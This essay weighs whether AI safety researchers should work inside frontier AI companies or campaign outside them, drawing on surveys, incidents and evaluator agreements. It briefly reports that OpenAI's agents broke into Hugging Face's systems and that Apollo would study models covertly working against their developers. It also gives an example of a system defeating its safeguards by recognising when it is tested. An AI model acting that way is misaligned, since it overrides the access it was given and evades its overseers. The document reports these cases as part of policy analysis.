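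Put this way, however, the charge is hard to disprove, because a company looks reckless if it ignores the dangers and manipulative if it discusses them. A fair test has to consider what the company does when safety conflicts with its interests. 80,000 Hours likewise advises job-seekers to look for actions that require sacrifice rather than statements. The charge would look false if a company gave up revenue to delay a model on its researchers' advice, when no law required it to. It would also look weaker if the company published embarrassing test results as readily as flattering ones, or supported rules that would restrict its own work as much as its rivals'.

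OpenAI publicly promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. In spring 2024 several senior employees left, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the computing power it was promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company may have meant to keep its promise, but the announcement would have earned it the same trust either way.

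On the other side, 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within about a year. So a company with a good reputation may spread better practices. But this shows only that companies copied a kind of document. It would be stronger evidence if one of them had delayed a launch to its own disadvantage.

Defenders of inside work can also answer that researchers who lend a company credibility can withdraw it. The 2024 resignations from OpenAI made many people think the company was investing less in safety than they had believed. A company that hires a well-known critic therefore takes a risk if the critic is free to speak and can afford to leave. The objection hardly applies to junior researchers, who have little reputation to lend, and applies most to eminent ones, who are also the most likely to be listened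 to inside.

### Public pressure

Another reason to stay outside is that insiders bargain within limits set by other people. Managers can ignore a colleague's memo more easily than a new law, and the compromises they consider reasonable depend partly on what they fear will happen if they refuse. Someone who makes legislation more likely may therefore help every safety researcher in the industry.

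ControlAI, a campaign group, has tried to do this through its Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff brief individual legislators about the risk that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction, and ask them to take a public position. If enough legislators do so, and the public becomes concerned too, the government will find it harder not to act. Some of the legislators may also become ministers.

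ControlAI has reported briefing more than 70 British lawmakers, and later more than 140. In Canada, one employee, Samuel Buteau, used the same method to bring together members of several parties, who signed a public statement. Parliament then held hearings on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These results are impressive for such small teams, but meetings, signatures and hearings are only steps towards legislation. AI also became much more capable during the campaign, and some legislators might have grown worried without a briefing, so ControlAI's influence is about as hard to measure as an insider's.

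Campaigns to persuade legislators suit some countries better than others. British prime ministers come from Parliament, and backbench members can sometimes force a government to act. In France, the president and a few advisers and ministries have much more influence over AI policy than legislators do, and a lot of the relevant law comes from the European Union. A campaigner there might achieve more by persuading three officials than a hundred legislators, although that influence could disappear at the next election.

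Campaigners also accuse insiders of settling for small gains. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has argued that advisers who judge themselves by how much of their wording ends up in official documents will mostly be counting ideas that officials already found acceptable. An adviser could count many successes this way and still have changed very little. The reply is that modest measures, such as compulsory incident reports, have a real chance of passing now, and that campaigners for a halt to AI development may neglect these measures.

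Part of this dispute is about whether many imperfect safeguards add up to a good one. Suppose an AI system must get past three safeguards, and each fails 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1 per cent. But if one ability, such as recognising when people are testing it, lets the system defeat all three, the chance could be close to 20 per cent. People who expect independent failures have good reason to spend years adding safeguards one at a time, while those who expect the safeguards to fail together have reason to demand something more drastic.

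Climate campaigning offers some evidence that outsiders can put a specific demand on the agenda without becoming popular. Just Stop Oil, a small British group, blocked roads and disrupted sporting events to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) combined an analysis of press coverage with opinion surveys. They found that the group had made the licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to address it, without turning the public against Britain's policies for reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions. In March 2025 the group announced that it would stop its disruptive protests, claiming to have won its demand.

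However, the group had little control over its press coverage. The most common subject category for newspaper articles about it was civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action. Berglund and colleagues also found it harder to judge the group's effects on support for the wider climate movement and on government repression of protest.

The best objection to the case for public pressure is that someone still has to turn public alarm into a decision. A frightened legislature may pass a useless law if nobody competent drafts it, and a company under pressure may do only enough to appear responsive. Insiders are therefore necessary, but it doesn't follow that there are too few of them.

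### Fewer critics outside

Every researcher who moves inside also leaves one fewer person to criticise companies and governments independently. Each move may be sensible by itself, but together they leave universities and non-profits too weak to check what companies claim. A researcher choosing a job has little reason to prevent this.

Researchers have strong reasons to join AI companies. According to Transformer, an average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far beyond any university's budget. Many researchers therefore feel they must join a company to study the best models, although some employees say they have little more access than academics do. Since about 2022, companies have also restricted what their staff can publish, so when a researcher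 joins one, the public may lose their findings as well as their criticism.

Returning to outside work after a job at an AI company may be difficult. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent testers may worry about a former employee's history, especially if the person still owns shares in the company.

The evidence that these moves have weakened outside criticism is thin, because Transformer relied on interviews and examples rather than a count of who went where. The steady arrival of new people is also a good counterargument. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and GovAI kept producing good work after Dafoe left for DeepMind. But replacing an experienced critic whom legislators trust takes years, and many newcomers may want company jobs themselves.

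Some of the best-informed outsiders used to work inside AI companies. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and went on to run the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The founder of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, came from a frontier company, as did several of its researchers. A rule against ever working inside would have made these people less useful.

Working outside doesn't guarantee independence either. AI safety researchers depend heavily on a small circle of donors, and many have close friends or partners at the companies. Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. It is the main funder of Transformer and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which discloses that Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. None of this shows that anyone has changed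 their conclusions, but critics who aren't paid by a company may still have reasons to soften their criticism.

### Whether radical outsiders help moderate insiders

If campaigners make insiders' requests look reasonable by comparison, the two groups may help each other even when they disagree. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, in which a radical group increases support for a moderate one in the same movement. A negative effect occurs when the radicals' unpopularity spreads to the moderates.

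*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about a campaign group with either moderate or radical aims and either moderate or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, for instance, the group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood over meat lorries. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The two experiments used different scales, so figures can be compared only within each row.

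| Average rating of the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act | 48.9 | 53.1 |

After reading about radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less extreme, identified with it more, and supported it more. The rise in support was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. The radical groups lost support. In the climate experiment, radical aims, as opposed to tactics, had no significant effect on any rating of the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that reading about the two groups one after the other probably strengthened the contrast.

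Later experiments have given mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments using invented newspaper articles, one about a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 participants) and the other about an American campaign against fracking (455). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only reduced support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French people were shown protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. It found no evidence that the extreme protests helped a more moderate group. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists and for climate policies.

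Studies of real protests have not settled the question either. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports a survey of the same 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the protests had an effect. Better evidence is that support for Friends of the Earth tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased more. Support for climate policies also rose, but not more among those people. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests. Berglund and colleagues say surveys around real events have supported the effect only "to a very small extent".

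*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments in Germany. It compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with coverage of the more moderate Fridays for Future. In the month after Last Generation received more coverage, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, as did comments at left-leaning outlets. Comments at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The benefits did not last.

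AI safety insiders can't rely much on these findings. ControlAI's aims are radical, but briefing legislators is a conventional tactic, and Simpson and colleagues found that tactics mattered much more than aims. Social Change Lab suspected that the effect works best in large movements, where people can easily distinguish moderates from radicals. Few people outside the field could do that with AI safety groups.

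The studies also measured what ordinary people thought of campaign groups, not what managers conceded to their own staff. A manager might accept an employee's proposal because a stricter law seems likely, even if campaigners haven't made the employee look more moderate. Managers might instead start to see their safety staff as the campaigners' allies and stop inviting them to meetings.

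## The case for going inside only on conditions

The objections to working inside apply to some jobs much more than others, so 80,000 Hours sums up its advice on jobs at frontier AI companies as "it's complicated" and asks readers to judge the role, the company and themselves.

### Role, company and person

80,000 Hours favours roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, information security, some governance research and designing safety frameworks. It advises against almost all other roles, including marketing, recruitment and operations, unless people trust the company's leaders and structures enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. Governance roles meet this condition less easily than security roles. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff often do useful work, but warns that they face a conflict of interest because their employer is helping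 to shape the rules for itself and its competitors.

The choice of company matters most when the value of a role depends on the company's overall direction. 80,000 Hours prefers companies that acknowledge catastrophic risks and have teams working on them, and it looks for sacrifices that match the company's words. It considers conversations with staff less reliable because, although most employees will be honest about why they think their work is good, companies tend to hire and keep people who believe in their decisions. It also expects commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike over time, which would make choosing between them less important. These criteria conflict with Shlegeris's argument, which favours careless companies that have few concerned employees.

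80,000 Hours wants applicants who understand the risks very well, question the effect of their own work, follow tight security practices, and are financially and psychologically prepared to leave. They should be less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, and they need good social skills if the job involves persuading people. Social skills and resistance to pressure don't always go together, since someone who gets on well with colleagues may hate to disappoint them. People are poor judges of how easily others sway them, so a frank friend could probably assess an applicant against these criteria better than the applicant could.

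### What has changed since 2024

Most of 80,000 Hours' assessments of particular companies date from August 2024. It said then that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind had expressed concern about catastrophic risks, while Meta had not. It cited AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on safety, which ranked Anthropic first, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. 80,000 Hours already had doubts about OpenAI, partly because the board fired Altman in 2023 for alleged dishonesty and he returned after employees threatened to leave.

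OpenAI's record now looks worse. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

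Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions. A sacrifice that a company had to make is weak evidence of what its leaders would choose freely. The pressure may grow, because Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

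Meta has moved closer to the others, at least in its stated commitments. In September 2026, executives from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But they gave up little by signing, so the accord doesn't count for much under 80,000 Hours' own test. The test is still useful, but an applicant shouldn't rely on the 2024 rankings.

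### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith applied this kind of reasoning to his own career. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power and how to prevent it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the written specification of how it should behave.

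He thought the work suited his background and would matter more as AI systems gained influence. He also wanted to see how the alignment approaches he had described from a distance would work in practice, and to work with the people most likely to use them. He acknowledged the important objection that most existential risk from misalignment comes from AI systems that disobey their specification, so improving the specification may not help much. He gave this some weight but still thought the job was worth trying.

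Carlsmith believed that Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. It could share safety research, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, and he felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. But he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing these things even if they would cripple its business. He also thought his decision depended more on the role than on whether the company was good overall, because he knew people doing valuable safety work at organisations he considered more likely to be harmful.

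His reservations were unusually severe for a new employee. He put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thought that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try. He published these views partly so that people wouldn't take his move as a broader endorsement than he intended. Publishing them partly addresses the worry that joining lends a company credibility, although many people will hear only that a well-known critic joined.

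Some readers thought Carlsmith's conclusions didn't fit his premises. One wrote that the emphasised passages gave a very different impression from the rest. Another asked what conditions would justify Anthropic dropping out of the race unilaterally, which Carlsmith had said it might at some point need to do. A third doubted that views like his were guiding Anthropic's lobbying, and suggested that employees who held them should press the policy team.

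Carlsmith's position is consistent, because someone can want a global halt and still think safety work inside a company is useful in the meantime. But the third reader was right to ask what employees with such views were doing about the company's lobbying. If they voice their disagreement only within their own teams, the company gets their skills without having to respond to their concerns.

Carlsmith also accepted that his move would add to the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic, which might encourage groupthink or make people less willing to criticise the company. Tests applied to one person at a time can't prevent this, because a hundred people could each pass all three and choose the same employer.

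### Safeguards for people who take the job

Someone who joins a company can decide in advance what would make them leave. This protects them from getting used to things they would once have rejected. Carlsmith's clearest condition concerned his public writing. He agreed to get Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there, but he could otherwise write freely, even about AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of writing he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. This condition is useful because he can check it against what he has published.

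Other conditions are harder to check. Carlsmith also hoped to leave if he concluded that working at Anthropic was a mistake, but he would be relying on judgement that the job may have changed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, has explained why the biggest decisions are hard to settle in advance. He told Wiblin that if he ran an AI company, no single capability would decide when he paused. In unclear cases, he would ask whether stopping would lead to regulation and persuade other companies to stop, or whether people would laugh and carry on. An employee could still write down smaller triggers, such as a transfer to product work or a launch before the promised safety tests are finished, and give a friend a copy.

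Even a clear trigger for resigning can have a bad result. If a company becomes careless and all its cautious employees leave as planned, there may be nobody left who can do what Shlegeris had in mind. A condition that requires the person to reconsider with outside advice may therefore be better than one that requires them to resign.

80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company, so that an employee doesn't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. Carlsmith also planned to stay in touch with people who had a variety of views on AI. But friends can't assess what they aren't allowed to know, and contact with outsiders can become risky. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni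 and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their personal phones. Even if that fear is unjustified, it will make people more careful about asking friends for advice.

Savings make it easier to resign without another job lined up. They don't replace the status or interest of the work, and they may look small beside shares that an employee will receive only by staying longer. 80,000 Hours says some people stay longer than they think they should for this reason.

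Refusing shares removes that incentive. Adam, one of Carlsmith's critics, considered refusal a basic precaution for anyone whose evaluation might show that further training or deployment was unsafe, because a shareholder would lose a great deal of money by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the shares for now so that he could donate, help his family and fund his own projects. He said he might give them up later. He also noted that an employee who refused shares might still keep quiet to protect a salary.

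If companies gave safety staff fewer shares without paying them more cash, strong researchers who care about money might choose to work on capabilities instead. Carlsmith discussed paying safety staff the same total amount in cash, which would avoid this problem. But that would require companies to change their policies, whereas an individual can refuse shares immediately.

Donating shares is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In the same discussion, one Anthropic employee said he had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity. He added that relatively early employees could get a 3:1 match from the company on up to half of their shares, while later employees got a 1:1 match on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $4 million, pledges half, and receives a match that rises and falls with the share price:

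| | At the current price | If the price halves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the employee | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Given to charity, with the match | $2 million + $6 million = $8 million | $4 million | $4 million |

Without the pledge, the employee would lose $2 million if the price halved. With it, the employee would lose only $1 million, but charities the employee cares about would lose another $4 million. An employee who mainly wants to do good may therefore have a stronger reason to want the company to succeed. Selling the shares and donating the cash would remove this added incentive, but the employee who made the pledge had not yet had a chance to sell.

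A fixed term of, say, two years makes a researcher reconsider the job at a set date, when they might otherwise stay out of habit. But it also gives them less time to earn trust, and managers who dislike their advice can wait for them to leave. If the important decisions come in a crisis, the researcher's term may end before it. A researcher who hopes for a renewal may become less outspoken near the end of the term.

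Secondment deals with some of these problems by giving the person a job to return to, as when the political theorist Rob Reich went from Stanford to the US AI Safety Institute. If the home institution pays the salary, the secondee has less to lose by disagreeing with the host. But the host still decides which meetings the secondee can attend and which documents they can read. The home institution may also discourage criticism because it wants to send more people there.

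Recusal means stepping aside from a decision in which one has a personal interest. It works best when the conflict is narrow, for example if a government tester used to work for the company whose model is under review. It is much less useful for an employee who owns shares in the company, because almost any serious safety decision could affect the value of those shares. The employee would have to miss the decisions they joined to influence. Carlsmith pointed out that company leaders have the most shares and the most influence, and they can't all step aside.

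### Six days at OpenAI

Researchers can also get inside a company without joining its staff. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated what had happened at OpenAI and published their report in August 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how their access grew. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but the investigation took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

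There was far more material than three people could read in that time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

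OpenAI redacted some non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. So people with no job or shares to lose may still soften a report because they, or others like them, will need access again.

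The investigation let named outsiders give a public account of a serious failure, which an ordinary employee probably couldn't have done. But OpenAI decided whether the investigation would take place, and it began after the harm was done. The researchers weren't there when OpenAI designed the test or chose its safeguards.

### Embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a more permanent form of access that September. Every frontier company would let a team from an independent body such as METR work inside it, with ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared this to banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to the plan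 immediately, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei's terms were generous. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not suppress findings just because they were unfavourable.

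Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Faculty, was less independent than this suggests. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess, and had called for protection from retaliation. Anthropic has discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would avoid this conflict.

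The companies and evaluators then disagreed over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control. One said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports. Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets, especially from someone who may later work with a rival, but judging how dangerous a model is may require the same details.

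On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models. The terms were much narrower than Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz detailed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will study | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
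| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only for that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo's six people would put in about 500 working days over four months, compared with at most 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. But more time doesn't guarantee wider access. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney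 Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no agreed standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's publication terms are stricter for what employees tell it. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This helps readers see where evidence is missing, but an employee's warning might still never become public.

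Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had chosen good partners and nobody had forced it to act. His most serious objection was that none of the four evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments. This check was the first task in Amodei's proposal. It is probably also the task that best suits a governance researcher, since much of it is comparing what a company promised with what it did.

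Evaluators are also in a weaker position than the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison. A bank can't dismiss a supervisor sent by its regulator, but AI companies admit evaluators by agreement and can decline to renew that agreement. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluation team. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and called for legislation to include embedded evaluators. Such a law would make evaluators more independent only if it stopped companies from choosing or removing them.

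## Whether inside researchers change what AI companies decide

Most research on this question has looked at staff who work on "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". They test products for bias, privacy problems and harmful output, write guidance for engineers, and review launches. Few of them deal with catastrophic risk, but their position is much like that of a governance researcher at a frontier company, because they want product teams to act differently and usually have no power to make them.

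### What company staff report

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who did this work at eight technology companies in the United States between February and July 2023. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers, and five were contractors or volunteers. The interviewers asked participants how they tried to make their practices a permanent part of the company and whether those practices changed any products.

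The participants had more success with the first. At the more advanced companies, product teams had to document possible harms and pass a responsible AI review before a launch, just as they had to pass privacy and security reviews. These reviews were often optional at first. Ethics staff asked teams to take part, and senior managers later made the reviews compulsory. Some staff also built fairness measurements into the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product, so the results appeared automatically.

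Participants had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over changing products to fix them, because fixes often interfere with a product team's work, while measurements seldom do. One scientist, at a company with well-developed guidelines and launch procedures, was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to block certain sensitive requests that people might misuse. The product team wanted to sell that feature and kept it, but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

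Three things did help staff influence product teams. The most effective was the argument that the law required a change, or soon would. One participant said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Staff also presented ethical problems as product faults, since customers dislike a chatbot that makes things up or insults them. Finally, a public scandal or a tense election temporarily gave staff more control, and some of what they built then lasted. For example, one engineer's tool for sorting sensitive content in high-risk periods grew into a broader project.

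Problems that staff couldn't justify with any of these arguments rarely got attention. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to do fairness work that hurt the product and addressed no legal risk in the near future. Staff also learned to propose less ambitious changes. One participant had stopped spending much time on recommendations such as collecting new data, because product teams tended to think about responsible AI only at the end of development, when it was too late for changes that large.

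Several of the inside researchers did not want more power. They thought their job was to supply good analysis for product managers to weigh against cost and usefulness. This attitude may be part of why product teams let them in, though a researcher who joins a company to influence its decisions might find it timid.

The participants' jobs were insecure. One said that the teams depended on "the whims of people in power" and that their work could disappear overnight. Several participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews. One company laid off a senior ethics employee, then informally asked a participant to carry on some of the work as a volunteer.

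### Boards that can say no

A formal veto might solve the problem of authority. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, studied boards that review an organisation's algorithms. They interviewed 17 people in companies, government, universities and non-profits between July and September 2023. Eight of them worked with such a board, and five of those boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead.

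| Sector | Boards described | Boards that could stop an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | 3 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 |
| Technology | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 1 | 0 |

The table covers only eight boards, so it can only suggest a pattern, but the pattern is plausible. Banks and hospitals were used to regulation and had staff who checked risky decisions long before they adopted AI. Ten interviewees said that fitting AI reviews into existing procedures like these was important to success, and fewer named any other factor, including support from leaders. Technology companies often have fewer such procedures to build on.

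A veto also slows work down. One interviewee in health said that full approval for a tool used with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints lasting three to seven weeks each. A frontier AI company that releases several models a year would be very reluctant to accept this. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees named tension between responsible AI and profit as a challenge, and seven said their organisations saw governance as losing money because it slowed development.

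### Have things improved since 2023?

Both sets of interviews are more than three years old. More recently, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. In the earlier studies, a single enthusiast often did the responsible AI work, sometimes after spotting a problem by chance. From 2023 onwards, researchers found more dedicated jobs, routine testing and compulsory checklists. Some companies also considered good documentation when judging employees' performance.

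However, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The work has become more professional, but it hasn't gained much power. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, which might have inclined them to favor industry, so this unflattering result is more believable.

The review also suggests that regulation doesn't always give staff power. A law can put a subject on the agenda and still produce little more than paperwork. Surveys consistently found that practitioners ranked privacy as their most important concern, probably because of privacy law. But in finance, healthcare and recruitment, where laws against discrimination already applied, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement without giving anyone the skills or support to do it.

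Similar complaints come from China. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people there who were involved in red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses. They found that organisational resistance and inertia made the work less effective, and that some red teamers were marginalised. Some participants worked in universities or for outside firms, and more than half had less than a year's experience, so the study provides little evidence about what a senior insider could do. It does make it less likely that the problem is limited to American companies.

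### What interviews leave out

Interviews with staff cannot measure how much inside researchers changed a company's decisions. An employee may remember a meeting where a manager agreed to delay a product, but doesn't know whether the manager would have delayed it anyway, perhaps because a lawyer had already objected. Staff can also underestimate their influence, because a manager may drop a bad idea expecting the safety team to fight it, and the team will never hear about it.

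The participants in these studies knew this. Many of those who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues admitted they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. Nearly everyone with a review board who spoke to Hadley and colleagues struggled to say what success would look like. They counted completed reviews or registered tools, and one person suggested that a good reputation and not being sued might be signs of success. Staff can't count the disasters they prevent, and they may lose their jobs because they can't show what they have achieved.

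Better evidence is possible in principle. Ahlawat and colleagues suggested that companies record how often they release updates that failed a bias test. If product teams released 45 of the 50 updates that failed, the test could have stopped at most five. A company could get stronger evidence by introducing reviews in randomly chosen product teams a year before the rest and comparing the two groups' decisions. But of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Such an experiment would also be almost impossible for frontier models, because each company launches so few.

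The studies may underestimate the influence of governance researchers in particular. Ahlawat and colleagues wanted to talk to the people closest to the products, so they did not seek out legal or policy teams. But many governance researchers work in policy teams, and participants said that lawyers' objections counted most. Someone who advises a company on future regulation may therefore have more influence than an engineer who measures bias. However, the study mainly covered social media and business software companies, so its results may not fully apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

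Individual cases are the best available evidence on whether inside researchers change decisions about frontier AI. They can at least show who acted, what authority those people had, and what else might have produced the same result.

### How safety frameworks spread

The safety framework is probably the most successful idea that governance researchers have brought into AI companies, though it came partly from outside them. In 2023, researchers from several AI companies, universities and non-profits published a paper on testing models for extreme risks, which set out much of the reasoning behind such frameworks. Later that year, ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR, was developing the idea under the name "responsible scaling policy".

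Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with helping. The policy defined AI safety levels, modelled on those that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic pledged that if a model reached a level for which the company lacked the required safeguards, it would pause until it had them. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own.

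Insiders clearly mattered to the adoption of these frameworks. An outside group can propose a policy, but someone on staff has to work out which tests to run and persuade the chief executive to sign it. Dafoe's team did the preparatory work at Google DeepMind. None of these insiders could have adopted a framework on their own authority, but they influenced the decision by having one ready that their leaders were willing to accept.

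The other companies might have acted even if Anthropic hadn't gone first. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and its guidance covered this kind of scaling policy. In October, OpenAI had announced a preparedness team and a plan to write a policy. The companies also drew on the same small group of researchers. 80,000 Hours gave Anthropic's example much of the credit, but these shared influences could explain much of the similarity between the policies. A reasonable guess is that insiders made frameworks appear sooner and in more detail, but that companies would have published some sort of safety policy anyway.

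Lawmakers then took up the idea. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, contains a similar commitment for companies that sign it. An employee who helped write one company's policy in 2023 may therefore have influenced what its rivals are now legally required to do. That influence could matter much more than any change to a single launch.

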